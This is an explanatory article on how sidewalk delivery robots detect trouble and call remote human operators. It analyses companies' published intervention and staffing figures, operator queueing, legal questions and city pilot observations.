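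No company has published how long its robots wait before calling for help. A two-minute wait is harmless on a wide, empty sidewalk but far too long with a wheelchair user stuck behind the robot. Instead of a single time limit, it would make more sense to shorten the limit when the cameras show that somebody cannot get past. Serve's robots apparently already recognize such people, but the company has not said that this makes the robots call a supervisor sooner.

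### Curbs, snow and broken paving

Companies deal with bad ground mostly by not sending robots onto it. Starship says it may pause service after significant snowfall until someone has swept the sidewalks. Coco's map includes snowbanks and flooding. Streeter writes that Serve's routing system accounts for risk and keeps robots in environments the company has designed and validated them for. Streeter names snow and ice in Chicago and afternoon thunderstorms in Miami as local conditions. These limits on where and when robots operate reduce how often a robot asks for help with the ground, but they rely on the company knowing about the bad ground beforehand.

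Which ground causes trouble depends on the robot. Starship's robots have six wheels on a bogie, a pivoting frame that lets them climb a curb one pair of wheels at a time. Heinla told Koetsier that they can also climb steps. A missing ramp blocks a robot that cannot climb, much as a wall would. Serve has not said that its robots ask for help when a ramp is missing, but it collects data on curb cuts. Burk Chun said that its robots also record hidden potholes and that the company shares this information with cities. A robot might record a pothole only after a wheel has dropped into it.

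The edge of a path is another hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes an account of a Starship robot that got into trouble when its wheels slipped off the edge of a path. The writer attributed this to Starship's decision to keep its robots far to the right, as Americans usually do when walking, which puts them close to where the paving ends. Keeping to the middle would be safer for the robot but less polite to other people on the path.

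### Stuck wheels and falls

A robot could detect that it is stuck by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far its cameras show it has moved. If the wheels have turned enough to travel two meters but the view has hardly changed, they are spinning in place. A jammed wheel would show up as a motor drawing a lot of current without turning. Both methods are plausible, but no company has confirmed using either. Starship would be well placed to use the first because its robots can locate themselves to within about an inch. Its rule about notifying an assistant after any stop may also cover a stuck robot, if the software treats spinning in place as a stop.

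Starship's public statements about getting stuck don't quite agree. In 2022, the company was asking pedestrians to help robots that had gotten stuck. In late 2025, Heinla, its chief executive, told Koetsier on a podcast that the robots "don't really get stuck" because all six wheels are driven, and that they don't need passers-by to push them. The difference may be due partly to three years of engineering and partly to Heinla promoting his product.

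The obvious way to detect that a robot has fallen over is with an inertial measurement unit, a small sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. If the sensor shows gravity pulling toward one side of the robot instead of toward its wheels for several seconds, the robot is lying on that side. Streeter lists such a sensor among the equipment on Serve's robots but does not mention falls, so this too is only a plausible way for Serve to detect them. It could be part of the company's monitoring for unexpected motion.

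Serve finds out about at least some falls. In Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026), Kashani said that 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries were incomplete, for reasons that included robots falling, infrastructure problems and human interference. Serve must have had some record of a fall to name it as a cause, but that record could have come from a worker who found the robot on its side.

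A remote operator can do little once a robot has tipped over. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a robot face down on a Los Angeles sidewalk and says that these machines can do most tasks except stand up. Kashani has said that Serve's robots are "built to handle being kicked over", but he probably means that they survive the fall. An operator can confirm what happened, speak to people nearby if the robot has a speaker, and send a worker, though a passer-by often reaches the robot first.

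Starship's help page does not mention tip-overs. It says that when a robot breaks down, it comes to a safe stop and a member of staff collects it "as quickly as possible". The wait must vary a lot. Heinla said that Starship has only two maintenance facilities in Finland and serves tens of cities where it has no employees. A robot on its side in one of those cities needs help from a pedestrian, a contractor or someone who drives a long way to reach it.

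Coco has not said how it learns of a fall. Rash told Business Insider that a stuck robot "looks sad and people run over and help it", but that does not explain what the company does if no one helps.

### Kiwibot's event classifier

Kiwibot is the only company known to have described software that recognized falls. NVIDIA's *Kiwibot, Jetson-Powered Robot, Arrives in San Jose with Shopify and Ordermark*, written when the company was bringing about 25 robots to the city, says that Kiwibot's main neural network classified events such as street crossings, wall crashes, falls and ordinary sidewalk driving. The network was convolutional, a type used mainly to interpret images, so it probably worked from the robot's cameras, where a fall would turn the picture sideways and a crash would fill it with the wall.

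This combined a place trigger (the crossing) and two event triggers (the crash and the fall) in one piece of software. Unlike a simple tilt or jolt reading, such a classifier can give the operator a label along with the alarm. But it can recognize only the events in its training data, and it might classify a robot in shallow water as driving normally.

The article does not say that a robot called for help when it recognized a fall. Engineers in Colombia were helping to monitor the robots in real time during the launch, so they may have seen the fall themselves. NVIDIA was also selling Kiwibot its computers and had reason to present the software favorably. Kiwibot has since replaced those robots with newer ones, and it is not known whether any of this still applies to them.

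### Impacts

Of these companies, only Serve has said that a detected impact triggers an immediate review by a person. It has not said how the robot detects an impact. The inertial sensor is again the plausible mechanism, since it would register a sudden deceleration.

By rough arithmetic, this works for hard impacts but can miss gentle ones. Serve's robots brake at about 0.5 g, so a detector has to ignore at least that much deceleration or it would report every hard stop. A robot that hits a post at five miles per hour and stops within two centimeters decelerates at around 13 g, far above that threshold. A robot that bumps into somebody's leg at one mile per hour and stops over five centimeters decelerates at only about 0.2 g, less than in ordinary braking, but it could still knock over an elderly person.

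A detector based on jolts alone would therefore catch damage to bus shelters more reliably than contact with people. Cameras or touch-sensitive bumpers could detect that contact, but no company has said that it uses either for this purpose. Harmless events, such as dropping off a curb, can also cause large jolts, and the system would have to tell these apart from collisions or leave that to the supervisor.

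Starship's rule about stops would cover an impact that brings a robot to a halt, but not one where the robot clips somebody and keeps going. Coco has not described any trigger for human help after an impact. After its own bus shelter crash, the company "quickly dispatched" a team to retrieve the robot and clean up, its vice president Carl Hansen told Popular Science. A remote operator had chosen the path through the shelter, so presumably somebody was already watching. Coco responded by telling operators that robots must never go through bus shelters, however clear the way looks, and by giving them more training.

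### Kicks, thefts and people in the way

The robot registers a kick as an impact. If Serve's system works as Streeter describes, a kick should go straight to a supervisor as a higher-severity event, although the company treats most kicks as trivial. Escalating it is reasonable because the sensor cannot distinguish a kick from a collision with a child. The supervisor checks the video to find out which it was, and if it was a kick, there may be nothing more to do.

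Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) reports that, according to Kashani, Serve does not call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous. The company pays for repairs, and cleaners remove graffiti at night "unless it looks cool". Kashani said that such problems arise in less than one percent of 100,000 trips. Only 11 deliveries in 10,000 failed for any reason, so if the true rate of abuse is close to one percent, most abused robots must still finish their deliveries.

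Serve's policy on reporting incidents to the police goes back at least to 2023, when somebody tried to steal one of its robots and the robot's video helped convict them. In a blog post summarized in Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*, Kashani said the company did not want to burden the police with every minor act of vandalism. According to the passage quoted in Malwarebytes' *Food delivery robots give captured video footage to police*, Serve reports violent incidents and serious crimes that may endanger the public, such as those involving weapons. Neither Kashani nor Streeter has said whether an attempted theft sets off an alarm on the robot.

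Starship has been more specific, saying that a loud siren sounds if anybody tries to break into, damage or pick up one of its robots. The robot must therefore detect these things itself. Starship does not name the sensor, but lifting should be easy to recognize because the inertial sensor would show the robot rising and the wheels would lose their load. In 2017 the operator could also speak to the thief through the robot, according to Michigan Public. Starship's help page no longer mentions this. On that page, the company says that constant monitoring, cameras and audio alerts mean it will detect improper conduct "immediately". It also says it reports theft and vandalism to the authorities, which appears stricter than Serve's policy.

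Heinla told Business Insider that nobody had stolen a robot in more than nine million deliveries, and that interference was so rare that Starship did not track it as a major metric. A company can easily check whether its robots have been stolen, but it has less basis for saying how rare interference is if it does not track it closely.

Coco's robots also have an alarm, which "tends to deter tampering", operations manager Jonathan Boeri told Semafor. He did not say what sets it off. Rash gave Asplund a different reason for the lack of trouble: the robots have cameras, a speaker and a microphone, and "Somebody's always watching". That fits Machi's description, in *Debrief*, of Coco's robots as remotely piloted from 2020 until early 2026. An operator who is steering a robot doesn't need a sensor to know that somebody has picked it up. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the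 streets, literally*, reports that the company's new model, Coco 2, drives itself instead of relying on remote drivers. If nobody is steering, Coco needs software that detects interference, and it has not said whether the alarm also calls an operator.

Other companies have said less about how their robots respond to abuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not reach Avride, which makes robots for Uber Eats, for comment after someone kicked over one of its robots. Kiwibot and Baemin do not appear to have published anything on the subject.

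Police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor who had made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). Peaceful obstruction like this is harder for a robot to recognize than a kick, because it causes no jolt or tilt and a person blocking the robot on purpose looks just like one who has stopped to read a text message. A robot that yields to pedestrians will keep yielding for as long as the person stands there. It can recognize deliberate blocking only by how long the person stays, or by trying to go around and seeing whether the person moves to block it. No company has said what its robots do in that situation. If the robot calls for help, the operator can send it back the way it came or try to persuade the person to move, but a company would be unwise to let its operators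 push past.

### Low batteries, breakdowns and lost connections

A low battery is the easiest of these conditions to detect and the least likely to need an operator's judgment. The software can turn down an order if the remaining charge won't cover the trip. Serve's annual report says only that a worker may fetch a robot with too little charge to get home. Starship's robots charge automatically, and Heinla said that the battery lasts all day. No company has said that a low battery alerts a remote operator, though the operator's screen very likely shows the charge.

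Breakdowns are different because a robot can stop anywhere. In January 2026 a train destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on railroad tracks in Miami. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) attributes the incident to a hardware failure and says that human safety pilots monitor the robot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* reports that the robot was on the tracks for about 15 minutes. If both accounts are right, a lack of monitoring was not the main problem. A remote operator can see a broken-down robot on the tracks but cannot move it, and 15 minutes was evidently not enough time for someone to reach it.

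Kiwibot's robots are supposed to get a supervisor when conditions such as good connectivity are not met. But a lost connection is the one trigger that a robot cannot report, so the company's own computers have to detect it. Networked systems usually do this with a heartbeat, a short message that the machine sends every second or so, and raise an alarm when the messages stop. No sidewalk company has confirmed using a heartbeat.

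The robot also needs a rule for what to do by itself. When Serve announced its level 4 robots in 2022, Kashani told TechCrunch that networks and supervisors both fail, much the same argument the company later made in its 2023 annual report. The company's press release, Serve Robotics (2022), says the robots can rely on onboard capabilities to operate safely. This implies that a Serve robot stays safe when the signal drops, but it doesn't specify whether the robot stops or continues to the customer.

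When a robot that a person is steering loses its signal, the only sensible rule is to stop. It has to notice the loss quickly, because at five miles per hour it covers about 4.5 meters in two seconds. Elinav (2025), a presentation by the remote-operation software company DriveU.auto, sorts remote control into six modes, from a person driving directly to a person who only monitors. In every mode except direct driving, the vehicle can still carry out a minimal-risk maneuver, which for a sidewalk robot would normally mean stopping, perhaps after moving out of the way. The presentation names Coco and Serve as customers but not the modes they use, so it shows only what their supplier offers.

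After the stop, the operator has the robot's last reported position but no picture. A good design might let the robot reverse slowly to the last place where it had a signal, using its own sensors to avoid people. Otherwise the company can send a worker or wait for the network to recover. Neither Streeter's account nor Starship's help page covers this case.

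## How often people step in, by the operators' own figures

The published figures below don't include the most useful number, which is how many times a person steps in during an average delivery. Baemin comes closest, saying that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their starting level, but newspaper reports of its announcement don't give that level. Other companies have given the share of distance their robots travel without help, the share of deliveries they finish, or the number of robots one operator looks after.

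| Company | Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | 2017 | 99% | autonomy, on an unexplained basis |
| Starship | 2026 | 99% | street crossings without human intervention |
| Kiwibot | 2019 | up to 3 | robots per operator |
| Serve | early 2024 | over 80% | share of its environment that robots can drive alone |
| Serve | early 2024 | up to 4 | moving robots per supervisor |
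| Serve | January 2024 | under 1 in 500 | deliveries needing physical help |
| Serve | second quarter of 2025 | down 25% in a quarter | intervention rate |
| Serve | March 2026 | 99.8% | deliveries completed |
| Baemin | December 2026 | 99.2% | distance without human intervention |
| Baemin | December 2026 | about one-eighth of the starting level | remote interventions per delivery |
| Baemin | December 2026 | over 20, up from 2 or 3 | robots per operator |

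Nearly all of these are the companies' own counts or estimates, which they gave to investors or the press.

### Baemin

Baemin's robots work around one of the company's grocery stores in Gangnam, a busy district of Seoul. Lee reports that the service began in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, which run 14 hours a day and deliver up to about 2.5 kilometers away. *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) gives the same figures for autonomy and staffing as Lee, but both articles draw on one company announcement, so Lim's does not independently confirm Lee's.

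The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometers a month by themselves. If that is 99.2 percent of the total, people are involved in about 56 kilometers a month. When the service launched, the fleet's entire autonomous distance was also 56 kilometers a month.

Interventions may have fallen eightfold because the robots became better at driving. But Baemin also switched its operators from watching the robots constantly to waiting for a call, and that alone would lower the count. An operator who is always watching will sometimes step in because a robot looks hesitant, a few seconds before it would have sorted itself out. Operators waiting for a call never see those moments.

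Lee reports that the company attributed its gains to this change in monitoring. Kim Byung-oh, who runs its robotics lab, gave a somewhat different account, saying that it had "gradually transferred decisions once made by people to the system", but did not say which decisions. Baemin has also built a system that updates the robots' maps with construction work and road conditions recorded during deliveries, which should help them avoid some blocked paths.

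Delivery times give a rough check. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose 17 percent while the time from dispatch to customer pickup fell 17 percent, so average speed over that period of each order rose about 40 percent. That would have been difficult if robots had often stood waiting for an operator, so the move to on-call help does not seem to have delayed Baemin's deliveries much. However, faster robots or quicker loading at the store could have hidden some waiting.

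### Serve Robotics

In its annual report for 2023, Serve Robotics estimated that its robots could navigate over 80 percent of their environment autonomously. It said this allowed one supervisor to "safely monitor up to four moving robots". It also said that as of January 2024, fewer than one delivery in 500 needed physical help. The company had just over 100 robots at the time.

Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 robots by the end of 2025. Its report for that year describes daily operations in much the same paragraph as before, but without the 80 percent and one-in-500 figures. A company may drop a number because it is out of date or because its lawyers prefer fewer numbers, so the omission is weak evidence about the robots.

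Newer figures measure other things. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Serve Robotics (2026) reported a delivery completion rate of 99.8 percent. Zacks, an investment research firm, wrote that the intervention rate fell 25 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025. That is a large improvement for three months, but without a baseline it could mean a fall from four interventions per delivery to three, or from 0.4 to 0.3, at which point robots would complete most deliveries without help.

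*Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*, a BTW Media trade commentary, makes the same complaint more broadly, saying the public record gives no remote-assistance rate for Serve's commercial deliveries. Serve very likely has one. Streeter, its head of safety, describes robots that flag trouble to a supervisor and escalate impacts automatically, and a company running such a system would normally log each event.

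Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist*, a repost of news from early 2022, also reported Serve's claim that its new robots could complete some deliveries in certain areas without remote operators or "followers", the staff who walk behind a robot for safety. The share of deliveries completed this way would be a good measure, because no remote approvals could go uncounted, but the report gives no figure for it.

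Baemin's count per delivery covers remote interventions. A count like this would miss help from followers on the street, such as the workers Cheon and Shin saw using phones to adjust robots in two other parts of Seoul.

### Starship and Coco

Starship says 99 percent of its daily street crossings need no human intervention. A robot in its fleet of just over 3,000 makes around 40 crossings a day, so if the company's figure is right, each robot needs a person's help with a crossing once every two or three days.

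If each of the roughly 1,250 daily interventions took 40 seconds, they would take about 14 hours in total, less than two working shifts for a worldwide fleet. Starship's operators must therefore spend most of their time on other work, such as dealing with blocked paths and breakdowns, or the 99 percent figure must leave out quick approvals and time spent watching.

Coco Robotics' *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* describes turning each "teleoperation event", when a person takes over from the robot, into training data for the company's driving software. These events are unusually good training data because the software records both what the robot was about to do and what the person did instead.

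*From Imitation to Alignment*, by He, Liu and colleagues, tests this idea on a robot that Coco developed. Their software drives with one ordinary camera and no map. They first trained it to copy recorded driving from a large fleet, using a method that can represent several good paths at once. This matters because a robot can pass a tree on either side, but the average of the two paths leads into the tree. Copying alone was not enough, because small errors add up until the robot faces a situation that the recordings never covered. The researchers then tuned the software on a small amount of data from human interventions, aiming to make it safer and more considerate of people on the sidewalk.

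Training of this kind could reduce a company's calls for help, but the work does not show how often Coco's commercial robots call for help. Coco's chief executive used ten robots per operator as an example when explaining the economics to an interviewer, not as a description of the company's staffing.

### One trip, six scores

Suppose a robot makes a 2-kilometer delivery with eight street crossings, each 10 meters wide. At every crossing, an operator glances at the video and taps "go", and the robot drives itself across. Halfway to the customer, a van blocks the sidewalk, and the operator steers the robot around it for 20 meters. The food arrives on time.

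A company could truthfully publish any of several figures for this delivery. The robot was 99 percent autonomous by distance. If a tap counts as an intervention, the robot needed nine and made none of its crossings without one. If taps don't count, it needed one intervention and made all of its crossings without any. If the company treats crossings as places where the robot cannot drive alone, 96 percent of the route was within its abilities. The delivery also counts as completed, and nobody had to go out to help.

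Share of distance also undercounts the help given to stuck robots, because a stuck robot covers no distance. A robot that waits four minutes behind a van and then gets permission to use a driveway may add only a few meters to the human share, and a robot lying on its side adds none. The measure captures long stretches of remote driving well but barely counts the blocked paths, falls and lost connections that take up an operator's time.

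Serve's figure is a share of its environment, not of its trips, so it could give a hard intersection and a quiet block equal weight even if the robots pass through one a hundred times as often as the other. A company can also improve such a figure, or its intervention rate, by choosing where to operate. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) said it had decided to concentrate its fleet on the opportunities with the highest returns. Those places may have wide sidewalks and short trips, in which case the robots will need less help even with the same software.

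The share of deliveries completed measures reliability for the customer, so it includes deliveries in which a person steered the robot all the way to the door. Serve's 99.8 percent completion rate and its earlier figure of one in 500 deliveries needing physical help both work out to failures in 0.2 percent of deliveries, but they count different failures. A robot that breaks down on the way back needs physical help after a completed delivery. If a shop closes early and can't fill the order, the delivery fails even though the robot is working.

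Even figures in the same unit may be a poor measure of progress. Starship put its robots' autonomy at 99 percent in 2017, when they still asked a person for help at road crossings, and Baemin's figure nine years later is 99.2 percent. The technology has improved a great deal since 2017, but a percentage this close to 100 has little room to rise. The number of kilometers or deliveries between interventions would be a much better measure.

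### Does someone steer Baemin's robots across every crosswalk?

Baemin's own figures make the headline of Rojas's article very unlikely. On a 2-kilometer trip, 0.8 percent of the distance is 16 meters. In that distance, a remote human could steer a robot across two narrow streets or one four-lane road, but could not also steer it around a blocked path. Steering it across eight 10-meter crossings would take 80 meters and lower the autonomous share to 96 percent.

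Operators could approve every crossing by tapping "go" without adding to the distance they steer. Baemin's staffing would also allow this. If its robots reach a crossing every 250 meters, the fleet makes about 28,000 crossings a month, or 67 per hour of service. At ten seconds each, approving all of them would take one operator about 11 minutes an hour.

The eightfold fall in interventions suggests otherwise. If an operator still approved all eight crossings on a trip and Baemin counted each approval, the current rate would be at least eight interventions per delivery, and the rate at launch would have been at least 64, or one every 30 meters. An operator with two or three robots would then have had to act about every ten seconds. Kiwibot's workers sent instructions at about that pace in 2019, but it seems unlikely for a company that already described its robots as autonomous. Baemin therefore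 probably either leaves approvals out of its count or no longer needs one at every crossing, but the published figures don't show which.

### Robots per operator

The number of robots per operator appears to have risen from three at Kiwibot in 2019 to four at Serve in early 2024 and more than 20 at Baemin in 2026. But Serve counted only moving robots, while Baemin seems to count every robot on duty.

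Baemin's fleet covers about 7,000 kilometers a month, or just under 12 kilometers a day for each of 20 robots. At a walking pace of 5 kilometers an hour, a robot would be moving for a little over two hours of its 14-hour day and would spend the rest parked, loading or waiting for an order. On average, only three or four of the 20 would be moving at any moment. More would be out during the dinner rush, so Baemin's operator probably has a harder job than Serve's did in early 2024, but the difference is much smaller than 20 against four.

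Fleet size can mislead in the same way. Serve had deployed 2,000 robots by mid-December 2025, but an average of 547 made deliveries each day that quarter. A ratio of robots to supervisors that counts every robot a company owns would make the supervisors look several times busier than they are.

Serve's accounts show why companies care about the number of robots per supervisor. In the fourth quarter of 2025, its fleet brought in $648,000, and its robots were available for deliveries for a combined average of 6,676 hours a day, so each robot earned a little over $1 per available hour. A supervisor responsible for four robots would therefore oversee about $4 of revenue an hour, well below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. With 20 robots, the revenue would be about $21 an hour, which might pay for the supervisor but would leave little for the robots. This comparison is somewhat harsh on Serve,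 since robots waiting for orders need little supervision and busier robots would earn more. Still, it suggests that Serve could not sustain a business with four robots per supervisor at its current volumes.

BTW Media's writer also points out that frequent calls for help at intersections, blocked ramps and construction detours reduce the savings from automation. A company can therefore cut its labor costs by making its robots need less help or by making them wait longer for it.

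### What happens when several robots ask at once

Rojas compares the people who remotely help a large fleet to a call center. The comparison is useful because engineers have known how to calculate callers' waiting times since the early twentieth century, when the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked them out for telephone exchanges.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one remote operator supervises 20 robots, each of which asks for help three times an hour, and each request takes 40 seconds on average. The operator handles 60 requests an hour, which takes 40 minutes, or about 67 percent of the time, and leaves 20 minutes free.

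But requests arrive unevenly. Sometimes two or three robots ask for help within the same minute, and all but one have to wait. If requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short calls and a few long ones), the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by the ratio of busy time to free time. Here that is 40 seconds times two, or 80 seconds. About a quarter of requests wait more than two minutes, and about one in 18 waits more than five.

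The wait grows quickly as the operator gets busier. With 25 robots, the operator is busy 83 percent of the time and the average wait is 200 seconds. At 30 robots, requests arrive as fast as one person can handle them, and the line keeps growing until the rush ends. A company that goes from 20 to 25 robots per operator because its operators seem to have spare time would more than double the wait.

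If two operators share 40 robots, each is still busy 67 percent of the time, but the average wait falls from 80 seconds to about 32 because a robot waits only when both are occupied. The chance of waiting more than five minutes falls from about one in 18 to about one in 280. Large fleets therefore have an advantage even if their robots drive no better. A small fleet with a single operator on duty, which may be how Baemin runs its service in Gangnam, has to keep that person much less busy to answer as quickly.

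Halving the length of each call reduces waiting more than halving the number of calls. If the 20 robots ask half as often, the average wait falls from 80 seconds to 20. If they ask just as often but each call takes half as long, it falls to 10. The operator is busy a third of the time in both cases, but with shorter calls a robot also waits less for the one ahead of it to finish. Baemin reports interventions per delivery, which does not include how long each one takes. A robot that asks a clear question, such as whether it may use a particular driveway, could save more operator time than one that asks less often but leaves the operator to work out what is wrong.

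The real wait could be longer or shorter. Robots on the same streets run into trouble at the same time, for example when rain starts or a software error sends several the same way, as happened to Coco in Chicago. Waits are longer when requests come in bunches than when they come at random. But a robot that is already waiting can't ask again, which shortens the line slightly.

### A wait on the sidewalk and a wait in the road

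On a wide sidewalk, an 80-second wait mostly costs money. The robot loses two minutes per request, including handling time, so at three requests an hour it loses a tenth of its working time. A 30-minute delivery would arrive about three minutes late, which is not far from the five-minute delay that Coco's chief executive considers enough to make customers want refunds.

On a narrow sidewalk, somebody in a wheelchair who is stuck behind the robot waits as long as it does, sometimes for five minutes.

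An 80-second wait is dangerous in a traffic lane. On a street with one car every ten seconds, eight cars would reach the robot before an operator looked at the video. A system could move requests from robots in the road to the front of the line, as the design study *Guiding, not Driving* proposes for urgent requests from road vehicles. But if the operator finished the current call first, and one request in 20 came from a robot in the road, those robots would still wait about 28 seconds on average. To cut the wait to a second or two, the operator would have to drop the current call at once, and would then still need time to understand the scene.

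A company can avoid most of this by requiring approval before each crossing, so that robots wait at the curb. But approvals join the same queue as other requests for help. Eight approvals on one trip, at 80 seconds each, would add more than ten minutes to the delivery and give the operator more work. To deliver hot food with many robots per operator, a company has to let its robots make most crossings alone or assign someone to handle only quick approvals.

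### Legal duties

The law could require a person to monitor each robot or cap the number of robots per person. Neither rule appears among the American state and city permit rules that Serve listed in its 2023 report, but the list ends in "etc.", so such rules may exist. According to the same report, the only certification that applied to operating sidewalk robots in the United States was UN 38.3, a set of safety tests for transporting lithium batteries.

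A legal duty to monitor the robots would need to define monitoring. Baemin's earlier practice of having operators watch every robot would clearly meet that duty. Its current on-call system would meet it only if the law accepted software that watches the robots and alerts a person.

A cap would be easier to enforce, but the staffing example suggests that it would miss differences in how long robots wait for help. In that example, 20 robots that ask for help three times an hour wait four times as long as 20 robots that ask half as often, yet a cap would treat the two fleets alike. A limit on how long a robot in the road may wait for an answer would address the danger more directly. It would also require companies to record their response times.

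City officials may already have some of this information. Streeter writes that Serve agrees on reporting protocols with city departments before it launches and sends them operational reports afterwards. Streeter does not say whether those reports include how often supervisors step in or how long robots wait for help.

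## What field studies and city pilots observed

Outside observers have mostly recorded delivery robots stopped by broken paving, parked cars, grates or snow, and strangers pushing or lifting them free. Companies, by contrast, talk most about street crossings. The observers' evidence comes from four city pilots, a handful of street studies and some experiments, none of them large.

### Four pilots with one company's robots

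In 2021, Pittsburgh, Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County tested Kiwibot's robots on public sidewalks with funding from the Knight Foundation. They had planned to test self-driving passenger vehicles, but the pandemic and slow progress in that industry put those plans on hold. Howell, Steckler and Larco (2022) evaluated the pilots for the Urbanism Next Center at the University of Oregon in *Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose*.

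According to Carey's *Pilot results* (2022), the robots completed 3,000 trips with no reported pedestrian safety incidents, and when they struggled, the cause was often overgrown trees or blocked or broken pavement. The robots were probably empty on most of these trips. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) report in *Sharing the Sidewalk* that Pittsburgh residents placed nine orders and Kiwibot added 1,400 simulated ones, in which an empty robot drove the route. Miami-Dade's robots mainly gave demonstrations, so that pilot adds little about what triggers requests for help.

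The evaluators worked mostly from a distance. Amanda Howell, the lead author, said in The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 406* that pandemic travel limits kept her in Portland, where she held weekly meetings with the people running the pilots. City and Kiwibot staff led the public events. The evaluation is therefore good evidence of which places the robots could not handle, since city staff had no obvious reason to hide problems such as cracked sidewalks. It is weaker evidence of how often a person had to help.

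The safety record also looks a little worse on closer inspection. Weinberg and colleagues list 17 incidents involving outsiders in Pittsburgh alone, including one collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. The two accounts may differ because a seated customer doesn't count as a pedestrian, or because they rely on different records.

### Broken sidewalks and a wide road

Before Kiwibot made deliveries in Pittsburgh, one or two of its robots mapped the streets. Much of the Garfield neighborhood was too difficult for them because the sidewalks were cracked, missing or obstructed. Streetsblog USA's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* (2022) quotes an evaluation that also listed overgrown bushes and cars parked across the sidewalk. Kiwibot kept many of its routes to wider or quieter sidewalks and never sent the robots out in heavy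 rain or snow.

Bad ground in Garfield produced few calls for help because the robots mostly didn't go there. Chase Klingensmith, a policy analyst for the city, told Carey that the robots would probably do well on college campuses, where buildings are close together and the sidewalks are in good repair.

In Detroit, the robots struggled to cross a particularly wide road before the light changed, even though a Kiwibot is faster than most people on foot. American guidance on signal timing generally assumes that pedestrians walk at 3.5 feet per second, which gives them about 29 seconds to finish crossing a 100-foot road after the walk symbol ends. A Kiwibot needs about 17 seconds at four miles per hour, the average speed Howell gives.

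Either the signal gave less time than the guidance recommends, or the robots drove slowly or started late. A late start is quite likely. Feller (2023) reported in *Watch your step* that, as of March 2023, Kiwibots still needed remote operators to cross streets. If an operator had to open the video, look both ways and send a command after the walk symbol appeared, the robot could easily have lost ten seconds at the curb. A company that wants a person to approve crossings at signals should alert that person before the light changes. The software could time the alert by watching the previous phase or learning the cycle.

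The Detroit road also had an inaccessible median, the strip between the two directions of traffic. A pedestrian who runs out of time can often wait there for the next signal, but the robots had to cross the whole road in one go.

San José's robots got stuck or tipped over at obstructions on the sidewalk, and people sometimes had to set them upright. Kiwibot had already worked in the city for about six months in 2020 and had mapped parts of downtown. A map doesn't help much with objects recently left on the sidewalk, though these incidents may have happened in areas the company added later. Drivers also hit Kiwibots several times during the pilots.

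Nico Larco, a co-author of the evaluation, told Streetsblog USA that the city "has to be walkable" for these robots to work. Many sidewalks are too narrow or lack a ramp at one or both ends of a crossing, which keeps out wheelchair users as well as robots. The robots are therefore a fairly good test of a sidewalk's accessibility, and Klingensmith saw more value in their maps of sidewalk conditions than in their deliveries.

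### Stuck in Pittsburgh

Weinberg and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University provide the closest look at what a stuck robot does. They watched robots operate in Pittsburgh for 25 hours over 16 visits between June and December 2021 and interviewed eight passers-by. They kept away from the robots so that nobody would mistake them for Kiwibot staff. A company worker stayed near each robot during the early deliveries, and later only a remote operator monitored it.

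On one visit, a vacuum hose ran from a shop to a van across the whole sidewalk. A robot stopped a foot short of it, turned around and drove away, then came back and did the same thing. Eventually a construction worker lifted the hose, and the robot rolled underneath.

The robot had clearly detected the hose, but it seems not to have detected that its own solution wasn't working. A robot that has turned back from the same spot twice should probably call somebody. A trigger that counts these returns would be easy to build, though no company has said that it uses one. The observers couldn't see the control room, so an operator may have been watching, but an operator couldn't have lifted the hose either.

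Later in the month, a robot fell into a grate at the edge of the sidewalk, sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". A woman read the screen and nudged the robot out with her foot. The display changed to "THANK YOU" and the robot drove on. This is the best outside evidence that a sidewalk robot can recognize that it is stuck, and it fits NVIDIA's description of Kiwibot software that classified falls. It isn't conclusive, because an operator could have triggered the messages remotely.

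Earlier robots gave passers-by less information. One woman spent about a minute inspecting a robot whose front wheel had dropped into the verge, then lifted it free. A man walking a dog posed it in front of another stuck robot, took a picture and left. The researchers thought the written message worked better than the siren, which people could take as a warning to stay away.

The paper describes at least four stuck robots in 25 hours, or about one every six hours. Serve said in early 2024 that fewer than one delivery in 500 needed physical help. If a delivery takes half an hour, that is one case in 250 hours, a rate around 40 times lower. Much of the difference must come from a different robot and two or three years of engineering. But passers-by freed three of the four robots in Pittsburgh, and a company that counts only the times it sends a worker would not have counted those three.

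### A written list of takeovers

Companies don't publish their trigger rules, but a group of researchers at Georgia Tech and Google published theirs for an experimental robot. Sorokin, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments*, sent a four-legged machine along six routes in Atlanta, 3.2 kilometers in all. It was a research project with no deliveries, and the robot had learned to navigate entirely in simulation. Supervisors stayed with it and took control in three cases:

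- The robot came too close to people or was in danger itself, for example just before a collision.
- It left the sidewalk and did not find its own way back.
- It had to cross a road, which its training had not covered.

Software could look up only the road crossing on a map. The other two cases depended on a supervisor's judgment about what was too close, or how long to let the robot wander before deciding it wouldn't recover. A company with operators on call would have to turn those judgments into numbers, such as a minimum distance from a person or a maximum number of seconds off the path. This is probably the hardest part of writing trigger rules, and the researchers could skip it because somebody was always walking beside the robot.

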